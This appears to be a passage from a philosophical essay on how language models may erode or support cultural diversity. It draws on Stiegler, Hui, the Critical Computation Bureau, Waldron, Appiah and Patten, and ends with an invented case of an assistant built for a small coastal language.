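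His most concrete example comes from finance. He reports that after the stock market crash of 1987, American market authorities wanted automated trading programs to differ from one another so that they would not all reinforce a fall. For example, suppose there are 100 programs, each sells once, and each sale lowers the price by 0.2 percentage points. If they all sell when the price is down 5 percent, the fall grows to 25 percent. If instead one sells at 5 percent, the next at 5.5, the next at 6 and so on, the first sale takes the fall to only 5.2 percent, which is not enough to trigger the second, so the fall stops.

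Language models could create the same danger. If most farmers in a region planted the potato that one assistant recommended, a single blight could ruin them all. Planting different kinds would protect them even if they all shared a culture, but coming from different cultures would not help if they still planted the same kind. Stiegler's argument therefore supports cultural diversity only as far as it leads people to decide differently.

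Calculation does not always eliminate the improbable, either. A model that always gives the most probable answer eliminates it, but one that gives answers at their real frequencies, as the models of Skobelev and colleagues nearly did, will give an answer with a frequency of 2 percent about 2 percent of the time. Stiegler could reply that somebody has already given each of these rare answers, and that a society in an unforeseen crisis may need one that nobody has given yet.

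Stiegler also disagrees with Hui about what all cultures share. He accepts the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan's view that certain technical tendencies are universal and that local conditions bend them in different directions, and he reads Hui as objecting to this. His main concern is that no tendency should ever win completely, because a single tendency without a counter-tendency would be death. He looks for diversity within each society as well as between societies. He writes that there is never simply "the language", only dialects, idioms and personal ways of speaking, and that democracy has to cultivate diversity in each citizen. By this standard, a Danish setting that made all Danes sound alike would fail, and so would a community that stayed distinctive by silencing its odd members. Stiegler calls for a new theoretical computer science that takes the need for diversity into account.

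### Can a system exploit a difference without erasing it?

A system might also wrong a culture even if it leaves that culture as distinctive as before. The Critical Computation Bureau, a collective of researchers in the United States, Britain and southern Italy, argues this under the name "recursive colonialism". In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, two of its members, Parisi and Dixon-Román (2020), describe colonial knowledge as a system that repairs itself through encounters with the unknown. Its defenders keep one picture of the fully human being, the self-determining European, and one measure of progress. They sort what other peoples know by that measure and so extend its reach. In *Secrets and Machines*, Plaue and Morgan (2021) quote the Bureau's description of recursivity as the function that "entangles cosmogonies within colonial epistemologies". A cosmogony is an account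 of how the world began, so this means that one people's account becomes an entry in another people's catalog of beliefs.

For language models, this would mean that adding more cultures can strengthen the standard by which developers judge them all. The Bureau's editorial in e-flux Journal's *Dialogues on Recursive Colonialisms, Speculative Computation, and the Techno-social* (2021) calls universalism and multiculturalism a "double pincer". With assistants, everyone would get the same model under universalism and each group would get its own version under multiculturalism, but the standard would stay the same either way.

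The best support for the Bureau's view is historical. Parisi and Dixon-Román draw on the scholar Lisa Lowe, who argues that capitalism expanded by using colonial divisions, marking out some regions for production and others for neglect, rather than by making all places and workers alike. A model with an accurate and varied Kenyan setting could likewise belong to an unfair arrangement that no alignment or diversity score would detect, if Kenyans labeled its data for low pay and the profits went elsewhere.

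Other parts of the argument are weaker. Parisi and Dixon-Román think it is no accident that programmers call one common recursive technique "divide and conquer". A program can sort a list this way by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results, but the name doesn't give the program a colonial purpose. They also draw on the halting problem, which Alan Turing used to prove that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They take this to mean that computation always remains incomplete, so other cultures could transform it. But the theorem applies to programs whoever writes them, and it gives no community any influence over a particular model.

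When Ethan Plaue wrote with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, it picked up his style, and the exchange began to feel "right" to him. He wondered whether this feeling came from the dominant views he had wanted the model to question. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how a user could mistake familiarity for insight.

Parisi and Dixon-Román welcomed Hui's idea of many cosmotechnics in 2020, but in *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics* (Dixon-Román and Parisi, 2025) they wrote that technodiversity may not be enough to break with a recursion that serves war and extraction. That standard is so high that it is hard to name any change to a model that would meet it.

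### Does a culture have to stay intact?

The philosophers Jeremy Waldron and Kwame Anthony Appiah deny that people need their culture to stay intact. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), Waldron responds to Will Kymlicka's argument that people can choose how to live only if a secure culture gives meaning to their options. Waldron agrees that options get their meaning from culture but denies that they must all get it from the same one. Many European children grow up with the Bible, the Grimms' fairy tales and the Roman legend of the twins raised by a wolf, and they learn from these stories even though they come from different peoples and centuries rather than a single culture.

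Waldron also warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged" and that loyalty to one can consist of old hatreds as much as old traditions. He argues that people who set out to preserve a culture often pick a favorite version and insist on it. The same objection applies to some forms of cultural steering, since a country setting made from one year's survey is such a version.

Appiah (2006) points out in *The Case for Contamination* that many of the cloths regarded as traditional West African dress are Java prints, which arrived in the nineteenth century through Dutch trade in Javanese batik. In a passage that Rule (2006) reproduces in *Cosmopolitanism and contamination*, Appiah treats individuals, rather than nations, tribes or peoples, as the proper object of moral concern. On this view, cultural difference matters because individuals' choices matter.

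Appiah also rejects the idea that people simply absorb the message of foreign media. He describes Sipho, a Zulu student who watched an American soap opera and concluded that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend. Appiah calls it "deeply condescending" to treat people like Sipho as blank slates, and adds, "And it isn't true" (quoted in the blog post *cosmopolitanism*, 2006). This is a good reply to any theory in which whatever colonized people do with a technology only strengthens the system.

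This reply is weaker when the technology adapts to its user. The makers of the soap opera knew nothing about Sipho, so he had to work out for himself what the story meant for his life. A personalized assistant does much of that work for the user. The employees who received AI email drafts kept most of the wording, perhaps because it suited them or because rewriting is tiring.

Some people also want more from their culture than a supply of materials. *Cultural Success* (Patten, 2008) starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's observation that being attached to something generally includes wanting it to flourish. A woman who loves her language wants others to speak it after she dies, and a wide choice of other languages doesn't satisfy that wish. Patten distinguishes rights that help people pursue cultural success from a right to success itself. The distinction matters for the young because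 their elders can fairly ask for schools and books in the language, but guaranteeing its survival might require young people to speak it whether they want to or not.

Hui could accept most of what Waldron and Appiah say, because he wants people to create diversity and not just preserve it. The remaining disagreement is whether cultures will keep mixing once the mixing passes through a few systems. Javanese dyers, Dutch manufacturers and West African buyers had their own workshops, tastes and interests. If one company's model designed cloth for all of them, people would still mix styles, but over time they might have fewer distinct styles to mix.

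### Who speaks for the culture?

Members of a culture may want a model that gets their customs right, such as when a guest should take off his shoes. If developers, out of respect, decline to model them, the model will still answer questions about their lives from its default. JEV's default, for example, was closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones. Email drafts in a foreign style also changed people's writing far more than drafts in their own style did. People who will use an assistant anyway will realistically get one that models somebody else if it doesn't model them. This is a strong reason to model them well if they want it, but not a reason to override a refusal. People who don't use the assistant may lose little by refusing.

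But members of a culture disagree about what they want, and talk of "a culture" can hide this. A young woman may ask an assistant how other women in her community have avoided an arranged marriage, while her uncle might want it to explain why she should accept one. If developers present either answer as the culture's own, they take a side in that disagreement.

Hui says that people, whom he doesn't name, accuse him of a related mistake, essentialism, or treating a culture as if it had a fixed core. He told Kunstkritikk that some had judged his books by their titles, and he told e-flux that anyone who explains differences runs this risk but that ignoring differences is no solution. He says he studies Chinese thought to find incompatibilities from which new thinking can emerge. He also denies that birth determines what a person can master. He says a Japanese pianist who has studied Chopin in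 Poland can play his music as well as a Pole can, although her early education may affect her interpretation. Hui separates his project from that of traditionalists such as the Russian writer Aleksandr Dugin. Alex Taek-Gwang Lee criticizes Hui's broad use of "recursion", but Lee's *After Europe, Before the World* credits Hui with refusing a return to cultural essence.

These answers deal with the charge that Hui thinks cultures never change, but they are less successful against the complaint that he lets a small part of a culture stand for the whole. His account of Chinese thought relies heavily on Confucian and Daoist classics and on landscape painting, an art of educated men. When the critic Barry Schwabsky asked him about favoring canonical works, Hui conceded that thinking in concepts brings generalizations that "could be problematic". China's peasants, Muslims and weavers had techniques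 and stories too. A developer who trained a "Chinese" model mainly on the classics would repeat Hui's selection, with much greater consequences.

### A small language and a fluent assistant

An invented case shows where these positions differ. Suppose 3,000 people on a coast speak their own language, and most of the fluent speakers are over sixty. A company uses recordings of them to build an assistant that speaks the language well. Teenagers who used to answer their grandparents in the national language start chatting with it and ask it for the old stories. In one story, two brothers quarrel over a fishing ground. Three families tell it, only in winter, and each gives it a different ending that supports its own claim to fish there. The assistant tells it all year, usually with the ending most common in the recordings.

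Appiah would probably see a gain, since the teenagers chose the assistant and now speak a language they had been giving up. He would have reason to change his mind if they had no real choice, for instance if their school had dismissed its language teacher and marked them on the assistant's version. Waldron would not consider the disappearance of two endings a gain or a loss in itself, as long as the teenagers had enough stories from somewhere to make sense of their lives. He would not even mind a dragon borrowed from another country's tales. He would object if the company, or the elders, declared one version authentic and held everyone to it. The elders might find little comfort in this because, as Patten's argument suggests, they are attached to this particular practice and want it to go on.

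Hui's verdict would depend on what the teenagers did next. In Afterall, he writes that knowledge has a future only if it can take part in "the life of the mind". Being able to recite the story to tourists would not count for much by that standard. He told e-flux about a video in which an Indigenous man was explaining his people's cosmology at a blackboard when his iPhone rang. Hui wanted to know how the phone and the cosmology were related, and thought there must be a problem if they were not. One could ask the same about the assistant and the story. The winter rule and the rival endings might lead the community to design an assistant that refused to tell the story in summer and sent listeners to the families for the endings. Hui could then call the case a gain, and even a small piece of technodiversity.

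Stiegler would count how many endings the story still has and how many people still tell it. If one standard version replaced three, he would call it a loss even if every teenager knew that version by heart. He would also ask whether they could still tell the story without the assistant, since he worried about people losing their knowledge to machines, which he called proletarianization. If they began to argue over the endings and invented a fourth, his own argument would require him to call that a gain.

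The Critical Computation Bureau would look at what the company did with the recordings. If the company used them to improve products it sold elsewhere, the speakers would have supplied raw material, and getting a fluent assistant in return would not make the exchange fair. This objection would be weaker if the community owned the recordings and could withdraw them, but Dixon-Román and Parisi have doubts about technodiversity and might still raise it.

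Nearly all these verdicts also depend on what the teenagers would have heard without the assistant. If the grandparents were still telling the story every winter and the teenagers stopped coming, the assistant has taken the grandparents' place. If the teenagers had stopped coming years earlier, the assistant has displaced nobody, and it may even prompt a few of them to go back and ask which ending is right. The grandparents would know which of these had happened, but the company's usage figures could look the same in both cases.
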